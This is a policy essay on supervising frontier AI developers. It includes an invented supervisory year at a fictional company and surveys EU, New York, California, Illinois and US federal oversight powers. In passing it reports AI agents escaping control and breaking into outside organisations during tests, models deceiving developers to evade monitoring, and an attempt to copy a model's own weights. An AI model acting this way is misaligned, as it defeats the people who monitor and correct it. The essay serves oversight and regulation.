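A supervisor's remit can also widen. Wills worries that an agency set up to prevent the worst harms will take on other problems and pay less attention to its original task. Legislators may find it convenient to give questions about privacy or discrimination to the only officials with access to the companies. This is hard to avoid. ARI's blueprint, for example, starts with five areas of risk, including cyberattacks, weapons and "harmful manipulation", and lets the regulator add areas but not remove them. Its main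 protection is that the whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Requiring the legislature to vote on each new area might work better.

Information security is the hardest of these objections to answer. A supervisor of five developers would hold a list of unrepaired weaknesses at all five, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. ARI would keep filings confidential, protect them according to their sensitivity and exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests. Supervisors can also study the most sensitive material on the company's own machines without taking a copy. They rarely need model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and have even less use for secret training algorithms, but they do need to know which safeguards have failed. Supervision therefore carries some risk of leaks, and a government shouldn't collect the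 list of weaknesses unless it can protect it.

### Could officials do it well enough?

Supervision works only if officials learn about a problem in time and understand it. That favours continuous attention over an annual inspection. A developer can prepare for a scheduled visit, and it can learn to score well on a fixed report without becoming any safer. It may also change its models, staff and methods several times between inspections, and by the next one it may be too late to reverse a bad decision.

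A separate argument for giving each company its own team is that developers organise their work differently, and the same figure can mean different things at two of them. Ten reported near misses might be alarming at a company that usually reports one, but reassuring at one that has just made reporting easier. Officials who have followed a company for a year are more likely to know which interpretation is right. The company's staff may also tell them about small worries, since both sides expect to deal with each other again.

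Frontier AI, like large-scale banking and nuclear power, has few enough companies and large enough potential losses to justify dedicated supervisory teams. Finding enough qualified people for them is harder. Wills thinks some talented people will accept a lower salary to serve the public and have real authority over decisions.

Without an agreed measure of danger, supervisors could look at a company's control over its systems. They might track how much of its agents' activity the company monitors, how long staff take to notice a failed safeguard and how often managers skip a planned test. These figures can show that control is getting worse, which often justifies a question or a repair, but not how much control is enough. Companies could also improve the figures artificially, for example by counting a crude keyword filter as monitoring.

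This weakens Wills's argument more than he seems to allow. When people understand the technology less, good rules are harder to write, which makes his first condition easier to meet, but supervisors also find it harder to recognise danger, which makes his third harder to meet. The argument works best for problems that a competent outsider with access can recognise, such as missing logs, ignored warnings and untested emergency plans. It works less well if the danger lies in a property of the model that nobody knows how to detect. Supervisors could still learn that the company doesn't know how to detect it, and stop the company from claiming that it does.

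### A year at an imaginary developer

The programme below is an illustration. No government runs it, and the company, Larkfield, doesn't exist. The numbers are invented unless the text names a source.

Larkfield spends $4 billion a year on AI research and uses its newest models internally for months before release. A team of 12 officials supervises it: a lead supervisor, a deputy, four specialists in training and testing, two in security, two in the monitoring of AI agents and two in company governance. If each official cost $800,000 a year, the team would cost $9.6 million, or about 0.24% of Larkfield's research spending. Larkfield pays this through a fee.

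In January the lead supervisor writes a plan that lists Larkfield's main risks. The supervisor gives Larkfield the meeting calendar and the list of data it must send, but does not disclose the subjects of later examinations.

| How often | Officials | Larkfield staff | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Monitoring specialists | Engineers who run internal agents and handle incidents | Anything unusual since the last meeting |
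| Every two weeks | Training and testing specialists | Heads of current training runs | Changes of plan and surprising results |
| Monthly | Lead supervisor and security specialists | Executive responsible for the safety framework, head of security | Overdue repairs and decisions coming up |
| Quarterly | Lead supervisor and deputy | Chief executive, then board members without executives present | Largest risks and any disagreements |
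| Twice a year | Any two members of the team | 20 employees whom the team picks | Whether daily work matches written policy |

Larkfield sends data on five subjects. The weekly reports are short and mostly automatic, while the quarterly ones need more explanation.

| Subject | Weekly | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Models newly in use and new permissions for agents | Full list of internal models and their uses | Share of research computing that goes to autonomous AI work |
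| Incidents | Every incident and near miss | Causes and unfinished repairs | Repeated patterns, and incidents that staff downgraded |
| Monitoring coverage | Share and number of agent actions that nobody monitored | Results of human checks on a random sample of logs | Results of tests with planted misbehaviour |
| Safeguard failures | Safeguards that failed or that staff switched off | Time taken to notice and repair each failure | Results of deliberate attempts to break safeguards |
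| Training plans | Changes to runs in progress | Runs due to start within three months | Plans for the next year, with the tests for each run |

The measure of autonomous work comes from ARI, which prefers figures that an examiner can check over a developer's own estimates of how much researchers' time AI replaces. ARI also proposes that developers report how much of the AI's work a human examined. If the automation of Larkfield's research changes substantially between quarterly reports, the company must tell the team within four business days, as ARI proposes. It must report a serious incident within 24 hours.

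The team asks for the number of unmonitored actions as well as the percentage because the percentage alone can mislead. In March, Larkfield's agents take 10 million actions a week and the company monitors 98% of them, which leaves 200,000 unmonitored. By June the agents take 40 million actions a week and the company monitors 96%. The percentage has hardly changed, but

40,000,000 × 0.04 = 1,600,000

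actions a week now go unmonitored, eight times as many as in March.

Some events start a deeper examination automatically:

- The number of unmonitored actions doubles within a month.
- A safeguard stays off for more than 24 hours without written approval from a named manager.
- A model passes a danger threshold in Larkfield's own safety framework, and the company doesn't respond as the framework requires.
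- Larkfield reports a serious incident late.
- An employee makes a credible report of a violation.

Larkfield knows these triggers in advance, which makes the supervisors more predictable. But it could also learn to stay just below the triggers, so the lead supervisor can start an examination for another reason after recording it in writing.

The rise in unmonitored actions sets off an examination before the end of June. Three officials spend two weeks at Larkfield, where they read logs on the company's machines and interview the people involved. They learn that one research group moved its agents to a new computing cluster in April and left out the monitoring software to meet a deadline. The group's manager accepted the risk in a conversation that nobody recorded. An engineer had objected but doesn't know whether anyone senior heard about the objection.

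To address this kind of failure, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that before a company acts on an important decision, it should record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The supervisor would read the whole record, but the public summary would omit the names of people who objected. Larkfield's supervisors recommend such a record for any decision to run agents without monitoring.

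They also have to decide what to order. Wills would let supervisors go as far as revoking a licence in extreme cases, but Larkfield's supervisors have narrower powers. The lead supervisor can order repairs and restrict what internal agents may do. Only a more senior official can delay a release or a training run, for up to 30 days and with written reasons. Larkfield can appeal to an independent panel, which has five working days to answer. In an emergency, the government must use ARI's 72-hour order and go to court if it wants more time.

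The supervisors may not choose Larkfield's research topics, object to the political opinions in its models' answers or take away a copy of the weights.

In this case, the lead supervisor gives Larkfield 14 days to install the monitoring software. Until then, agents on the new cluster may continue their current work but can't receive new permissions. Larkfield sends its repair plan the next day. If the supervisors don't reply to a plan within ten working days, the company may go ahead with it. But if a model has passed a danger threshold, Larkfield must wait until the two sides have settled any dispute over the model's safeguards.

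In September the team tests whether Larkfield can stop its own systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the power to stop an AI system is unproven until someone has used it or tested it in front of an independent observer. The supervisors arrive one morning and ask the company to halt every internal agent, which takes 50 minutes because some agents restart automatically and the engineer who knows how to prevent it is on a flight. Larkfield repeats the test in October and finishes in six minutes.

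In November the team joins the supervisors of other developers to compare how each company decides what its agents may do. In December the lead supervisor sends Larkfield's board a written assessment. It lists the remaining problems and reports how many decisions managers changed after a challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this count more informative than the number of times anyone stopped a system.

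The comparison shows that two other developers had also run agents on unmonitored clusters. The supervisors propose an industry-wide rule that no company may start agents on a cluster until its monitoring works there. *From Principles to Rules* predicts that regulation will develop this way. Larkfield's supervisors lose some discretion over this question, and its engineers no longer have to guess what the supervisors will accept.

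## What can the European Union's AI Office demand, and what has it demanded?

The AI Office can legally obtain much of what Larkfield's imaginary supervisors received, but it has far fewer people for the job. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Christoph (2026) ranks its powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

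According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can generate language. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and its developer takes on extra duties. The Commission is reviewing this higher threshold, which is a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047.

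These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Office may therefore not yet be able to act on these older models.

### What arrives without a request

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Office can therefore hear about a model while it is still in training. This partly solves the problem Kwon and Casper describe, in which a regulator doesn't know what to ask about.

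The Act also requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Most of the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

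A signatory writes a safety and security framework explaining how it will measure its models' risks and when it would consider them too high. It then writes a report on each model, with the results of its risk assessment and its reasons for thinking the model safe enough to release. The Office receives both, normally unredacted.

| What a signatory sends | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Within 5 business days of approving it, which must happen within 4 weeks of notifying the Commission about the model |
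| Model report | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updated model report | Within 5 business days of completing it, and at least every 6 months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
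| First report of a death | 10 days |
| First report of serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Later reports on the same incident | At least every 4 weeks until the company resolves it, then a final report within 60 days |

The deadline for a first incident report runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If engineers notice strange traffic in May but don't connect it to the model until July, the deadline runs from July.

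These reports give the Office regular information about each signatory, but they leave two large gaps. An incident counts as serious only if it led to harm, so a model's failed attempt to copy its own weights may never be reported. The main model report is also not due until release, so a company could use a model internally for six months to write code and run experiments before the Office sees a full account of the model's risks. Larkfield's supervisors would have received reports of near misses and a list of internal models throughout that time.

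Employees may fill some of these gaps. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Information requests

The Commission's first formal power, under Article 91 of the AI Act, is to ask a developer for the documents that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts that advises the Office can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf.

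A Federal Reserve team can ask a bank for any report the bank produces, but the AI Office has to connect its questions to a duty in the Act. This will often be easy, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is so broad that most questions about a model's safety should qualify.

The bigger difference is that, under Article 91, a company's lawyers may reply on its behalf. The company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading. A lawyer's written answer will probably be accurate, but an engineer in a weekly meeting is more likely to mention something nobody asked about.

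The articles on general-purpose models don't give the Office a right to interview employees or enter a developer's premises. It does have these powers over some AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model, as a legal commentary on Mondaq points out. So officials could apparently inspect a chatbot at the company's premises, but would have to request information about the underlying model in writing.

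### Dialogue and model evaluations

The AI Office can invite the developer to a "structured dialogue" before it sends a request. It can also do this before asking for access to a model, to learn about the company's internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The law doesn't require this step, so officials can skip it when they are in a hurry.

Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself only if the company's documents weren't enough to judge compliance or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a formal alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult a board of representatives from the EU's member states.

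The Act mentions access through a programming interface, which lets outsiders send questions to a model, and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July 2026, makes this much more specific. The Commission can ask for:

- access inside the company's own systems
- source code and model weights
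- the computers that run the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it

The regulation allows this access to match or exceed what the company's own employees have. The developer must remove technical constraints that would seriously hamper the evaluation. An official who tests only the public version of a model learns how well its refusals work, but may learn little about what a thief could do with the weights or what staff can do with a helpful-only version.

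The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the officials do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. With such logs, a company could read the Commission's test questions and train its next model to answer them well, or work out which weakness the officials suspected. But logs also help to catch intruders, so switching them off around model weights is risky. Logs could also settle a later argument about whether the officials had run a test properly. A sensible compromise would be for the Commission to keep its own secure log.

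Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. When the Commission judges their independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and any contract with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert. This flexibility is useful because, as Christoph warns, few independent evaluators can assess frontier models, and many people with the right experience got it by working with the developers. The company can object to a particular expert if it gives reasons.

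The Commission is also preparing to run its own tests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI.

One short provision in the regulation could become important for continuous oversight. It lets the Commission decide how, and for how long, a company shares information in "real or near real-time" through a software connection. This provision might allow a feed of the number of unmonitored agent actions, like Larkfield's, if the Commission could show that it needed the data to judge compliance.

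### Required measures and binding commitments

When the Commission wants a company to change something, it uses Article 93. The article describes this as "requesting" measures, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

The Commission can ask a developer to comply with basic duties such as documentation and copyright policy, and to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Officials who learn from a document that a safeguard is broken may therefore have to evaluate the model, which could take weeks, before they can formally ask for a repair. They can still raise the problem informally, and most companies would probably fix an obvious fault.

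In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the European market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and initial evidence that the company has broken the law. The regulation sets no fixed time limit on these measures, unlike ARI's proposed 72-hour order. Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures, so a company that lost access to the European market this way might challenge the regulation in court.

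Many disputes may end in a bargain instead. A developer can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their behaviour to end an investigation. A bargain is quicker than proving a breach, and the company's engineers may suggest a better fix than officials could design. But the Commission might accept a weak promise just to close the case. It can reopen formal proceedings it has closed if the company breaks its commitments, the measures prove ineffective, or the risk from the model changes significantly.

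### Fines

Article 101 sets one ceiling for fines on developers of general-purpose models: 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine for:

- breaking the Act's rules for these models
- failing to answer an information request, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- refusing a measure under Article 93
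- refusing access for an evaluation

A company that ignores a request therefore faces the same maximum fine as one that releases a dangerous model without assessing it. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request or refusing access. Those figures match a different part of the Act, on misleading information about AI systems, and don't appear in Article 101.

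For a developer with €20 billion of turnover, the maximum would be

€20 billion × 0.03 = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. The calculation favours fast-growing companies because it uses the previous year's turnover. If this developer's turnover tripled to €60 billion, the same €600 million fine would be only 1% of that. A fine of this size seems unlikely to deter a company from hiding something worth much more.

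To fine a company, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It sends its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. An information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period. The total cannot exceed ten years, plus any time the case spends in court.

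### Signing the Code

A company that signs the Code gets a known way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has promised signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty. Christoph reports that the Commission's guidelines also promise them more trust. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must show by other means that it meets them. It can expect more requests for information and must answer them in more detail. When the Commission sets a fine, it takes into account any commitments a company made under the Code.

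The deadlines in the table above apply only to companies that signed the Code. Meta, the best-known company that didn't, must still report a serious incident without undue delay, but there is no set number of days. The Office can compare how long Meta takes with how long signatories take, which gives the Code some influence even over companies that rejected it.

The Office can reasonably send fewer requests to companies that volunteer more information, but it should base its trust on the reports it receives rather than on whether a company has signed. A company that wanted less attention would have a good reason to sign, and the two companies with the most publicised incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed.

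### From negotiation to binding requests

Before August 2026 the AI Office had to rely on persuasion. In 2025 it began holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex.

That spring the Commission was negotiating over access to two models that could help find and exploit weaknesses in software, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. European governments wanted to know what the models could do to their own systems, but the companies could decide who got access and on what terms. The American government could also intervene. In June, Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of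 technology policy, replied that Europe was not a security risk (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order*, 2026). In July the Commission published a cybersecurity plan that still relied on negotiated access to American models (Bertuzzi, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026).

The Commission's bargaining position strengthened in August, when it became able to fine a company that refused access under Article 92. But it still depended on Washington. If an American order forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to choose which government to disobey, and it might stop offering the model in Europe.

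The summer's incidents came just before the new powers began. OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies had told the Commission before the public learned of the incidents, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This suggests the informal relationship had some value, although it is unclear how much the companies revealed.

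In late August the Commission sent its first binding requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that they had gone to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The commentary on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which can't be right if the press reported them three days earlier.

The questions came in two sets. The safety set covered how developers secure their models against theft and other threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how developers monitor their use after release. The other set covered copyright and the summaries of training data that developers must publish. According to Mondaq, this second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published these summaries or joined the informal dialogues. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that requests had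 gone to more than 30 companies in two main areas, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. His figure covers both sets, and the Commission hasn't said how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

The Commission also did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relayed Virkkunen's confirmation that they included some developers of the most advanced models, but not all, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some in recent months. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, and Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among those it had asked. The requests did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described them as a preliminary step before a possible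 investigation.

OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced more pointed questions. In October, Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the Office had first read documents that the two companies supplied voluntarily and found them insufficient. Virkkunen listed the same subjects as the August safety questions covered, so she may partly have been describing that earlier round.

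In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said that in October officials had asked for more details of the breaches and asked whether they affected any organisation in the EU. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

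Any case will have to address whether the Act covers these incidents at all, which lawyers dispute, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models misbehaved during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested a way around the exemption, since the incidents could show that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world, even if nobody intended it to. But a test that goes wrong isn't obviously what legislators meant by real-world testing.

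The outcome matters well beyond these two companies. If the Act covers what a developer does with a model internally before release, the Office can ask about internal deployment, where much of the danger lies. Otherwise, its strongest powers begin only once a model is on sale. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

### Who reads the answers?

Published estimates of the staff who work on the safety of advanced models range from 35 to 38. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports a slightly higher figure from Virkkunen, who told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds. Recent hiring, or a different way of counting vacancies and temporary staff, could explain the small difference. The 140 includes people who do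 not work on frontier models.

If the unit divided 40 people equally among ten developers, each developer would get four. Larkfield's team had 12, and the New York Fed's teams for the largest banks had about 20, including risk specialists. The 40 people also have to read model and incident reports, prepare evaluations and assess replies from companies on three continents. Outside experts can help with testing, but they can't easily replace an official who remembers what a company said six months ago.

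Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would allow 16 for each of ten developers, close to the size of a bank supervision team, but the companies may look very different by then. An EU law that took effect in July 2026 gave the Office more work by making it responsible for many AI systems that developers build on their own models.

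### Supervision or investigation?

Technical compliance dialogues are the EU's closest equivalent to a bank supervisor's standing meetings. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Together with the model reports, their six-monthly updates and the incident reports, the dialogues amount to fairly light standing supervision. The Office learns about a company before suspecting it of anything and can respond with a question or a suggestion.

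But the Act doesn't require the Office to assign a named supervisor to each company, or give officials a right to meet engineers every week. How much the Office learns from a dialogue depends mostly on how much the company wants to say. The possibility of a binding request should make companies more willing to talk than they were in March 2026, but only if they believe the Office has enough staff to follow up.

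The August requests fall somewhere in between. By putting similar questions to many companies, the Office could compare their practices, much as bank supervisors do in a horizontal review. If it repeated the exercise every year, it could track how security and monitoring were changing across the industry. The October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to an investigation, because they concerned particular incidents and might lead to a penalty. Evaluations under Article 92 could serve either purpose, but they require a specific justification, which makes them unsuitable for routine checks. Formal proceedings and fines are plainly investigation and enforcement.

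The AI Office both holds friendly talks with companies and gathers the evidence for fining them. An engineer who mentions a broken safeguard in these talks may help get it repaired, but may also give the Office its first evidence for a case against the company. After a large fine, companies might well send lawyers instead of engineers. Bank supervisors face the same difficulty, and they deal with most problems through confidential findings that carry no penalty. The AI Office could similarly announce that it will be more lenient about problems that companies report early and fix.

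## What can regulators in the United States and Britain see?

American state officials depend much more than the AI Office on what developers choose to write down. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal models. In California and New York, a developer counts as large if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois uses very similar thresholds.

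### California's emergency office

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) directs most reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. The Office of Emergency Services may therefore learn of the most urgent cases later than other authorities do.

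The report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a note of whether it involved internal use. Four kinds of incident qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
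- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

"Catastrophic" means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

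If thieves copied a model's weights and no one was known to have been hurt, a company that had signed the EU's Code would have to tell the AI Office within five days. SB 53 would probably not require a report until somebody used the stolen model to injure people. Of the four kinds of incident SB 53 covers, only deception by a model can warn officials before any harm occurs, and the company itself judges whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

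Developers send the state the summaries of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they pick. The summaries cover "any assessment" the developer has made, so they leave out risks it didn't assess. Developers can also redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the full version for five years but don't have to send it to the state, whereas the AI Office normally receives an unredacted copy.

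SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and allows it to pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The office can ask follow-up questions, and the developer may well answer, but the law doesn't give the office any power to demand answers, inspect a company or order a change. A company that learns more about an incident after reporting it may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

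Enforcement belongs to California's Attorney General, who can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Breaking a published framework counts as a violation, which gives the state a way to enforce promises that it didn't write. Other state laws let the Attorney General subpoena documents in an investigation, but an investigation usually starts from a suspicion, and the emergency office may not have enough information to form one. The fine is also small. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it comes to

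$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.00005

or 0.005% of a year's revenue. The AI Office could fine the same company up to 3%.

The state may learn more from employees than from the forms. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they take a serious concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a senior colleague. The Office of Emergency Services isn't on that list. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that an older California law also protects any employee in the state who reports a violation to a government agency. Even so, an engineer with doubts about an incident report will probably take them to the Attorney General, while the Office of Emergency Services holds the report. The two offices can share information, but no rule requires them to.

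From January 2027 both offices must publish annual summaries with the companies' names removed. If California's first summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether the year was safe or the definition of an incident was too narrow.

### New York's financial regulator

New York put its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, in charge of the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the act, creates an office in the department to administer it. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

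The definition of a critical safety incident is the same as California's, but the developer has 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days. The period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. The developer also needs the office's agreement to submit the internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months.

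The bigger difference is registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement at least every two years. *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026) gives November 2026 as the start of registration, but the statute does not contain that date.

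This is a register, not a licence, because the act does not require developers to pass a safety test before filing. The statement lists the company's offices, its main owners and three people who must receive government inquiries. It must also include any other information the office requires. The office could perhaps use this provision to ask for a list of internal models, which would give it a better starting point than any other American regulator has.

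With the three contacts, the office knows whom to ask, but it may not get an answer, because the act sets no deadline for replying to an inquiry and no specific penalty for ignoring one. The office can consider new reporting rules, including rules on what developers must send after an incident. This is the closest New York comes to a power to ask follow-up questions. An agency usually needs months to adopt a rule, though, and the rule would apply to every large developer even if the office had a question for only one.

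The office can't order a developer to repair a safeguard or delay a release. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its statement. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for each later one.

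RAISE may also miss much internal deployment, because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model that a company trains and uses entirely in San Francisco may not be covered until the company releases it or lets its New York staff use it.

New York still has the most promising arrangement of the three states. Developers pay for the office, which is part of a department that already examines banks. Whether the office becomes a supervisor depends on the rules it writes and the people it hires.

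### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois relies more on outside auditors. From 1 January 2027, SB 315 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also requires developers to send the agency summaries of the risks from internal use (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

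Annual independent audits begin a year later. According to a briefing by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the developer hires a qualified auditor who has no financial interest in the developer to check whether it follows its own framework. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. The law also sets rules on auditor access and record-keeping, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

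For the first time in an American state, an outside auditor will have to examine the material behind a company's own summaries. That is a real improvement, but officials don't choose the auditor, and yearly audits leave long gaps. An audit also can't show that a framework is too weak, which led ARI to keep some examinations in government hands. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 315, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

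California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate the people who would do such checks. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how private bodies can qualify as "independent verification organizations". A verifier may take a normal fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend a verifier, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

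No developer has to hire one of these verifiers. A developer that does can cite the audit if someone sues it, but a court will treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive, so the incentive is much weaker than the legal protection Ball proposed. Verifiers' annual reports to the state cover their own methods, funding and governance, and needn't include what they found at any developer. The law will therefore mainly give California information about the assessors, though *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a first-in-the-nation framework for assessing AI safety risks.

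The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with state law without registering. The agency may investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). During an audit, an auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company being audited. An earlier version would have extended the ban on accepting a job for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this. Without that longer ban, an auditor who hopes to work for an AI developer soon after auditing it has less reason to write a harsh report.

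### What Washington can ask for

The US government examines some models before release but says very little about how. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a critical essay in Tech Policy Press, notes that the order created no legal duty to take part and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The White House then said it would keep the framework secret.

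Companies may not be taking part entirely voluntarily. That summer an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for its first two weeks. De Mooy thinks companies probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying. That would be consistent with ARI's complaint that the administration was holding back models without stating its criteria.

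De Mooy asks which models the process covers, what happens when the time runs out, who gets early access, how a developer can challenge a decision and what the public will learn. She accepts that some tests should stay classified. There is a precedent in export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. Publishing the trigger would help companies plan without teaching them how to pass the tests.

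She would also let a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would stop reviewers from delaying a release by doing nothing. The rule would work badly if they found a serious danger that no existing law covered, but then Congress should probably grant the missing power.

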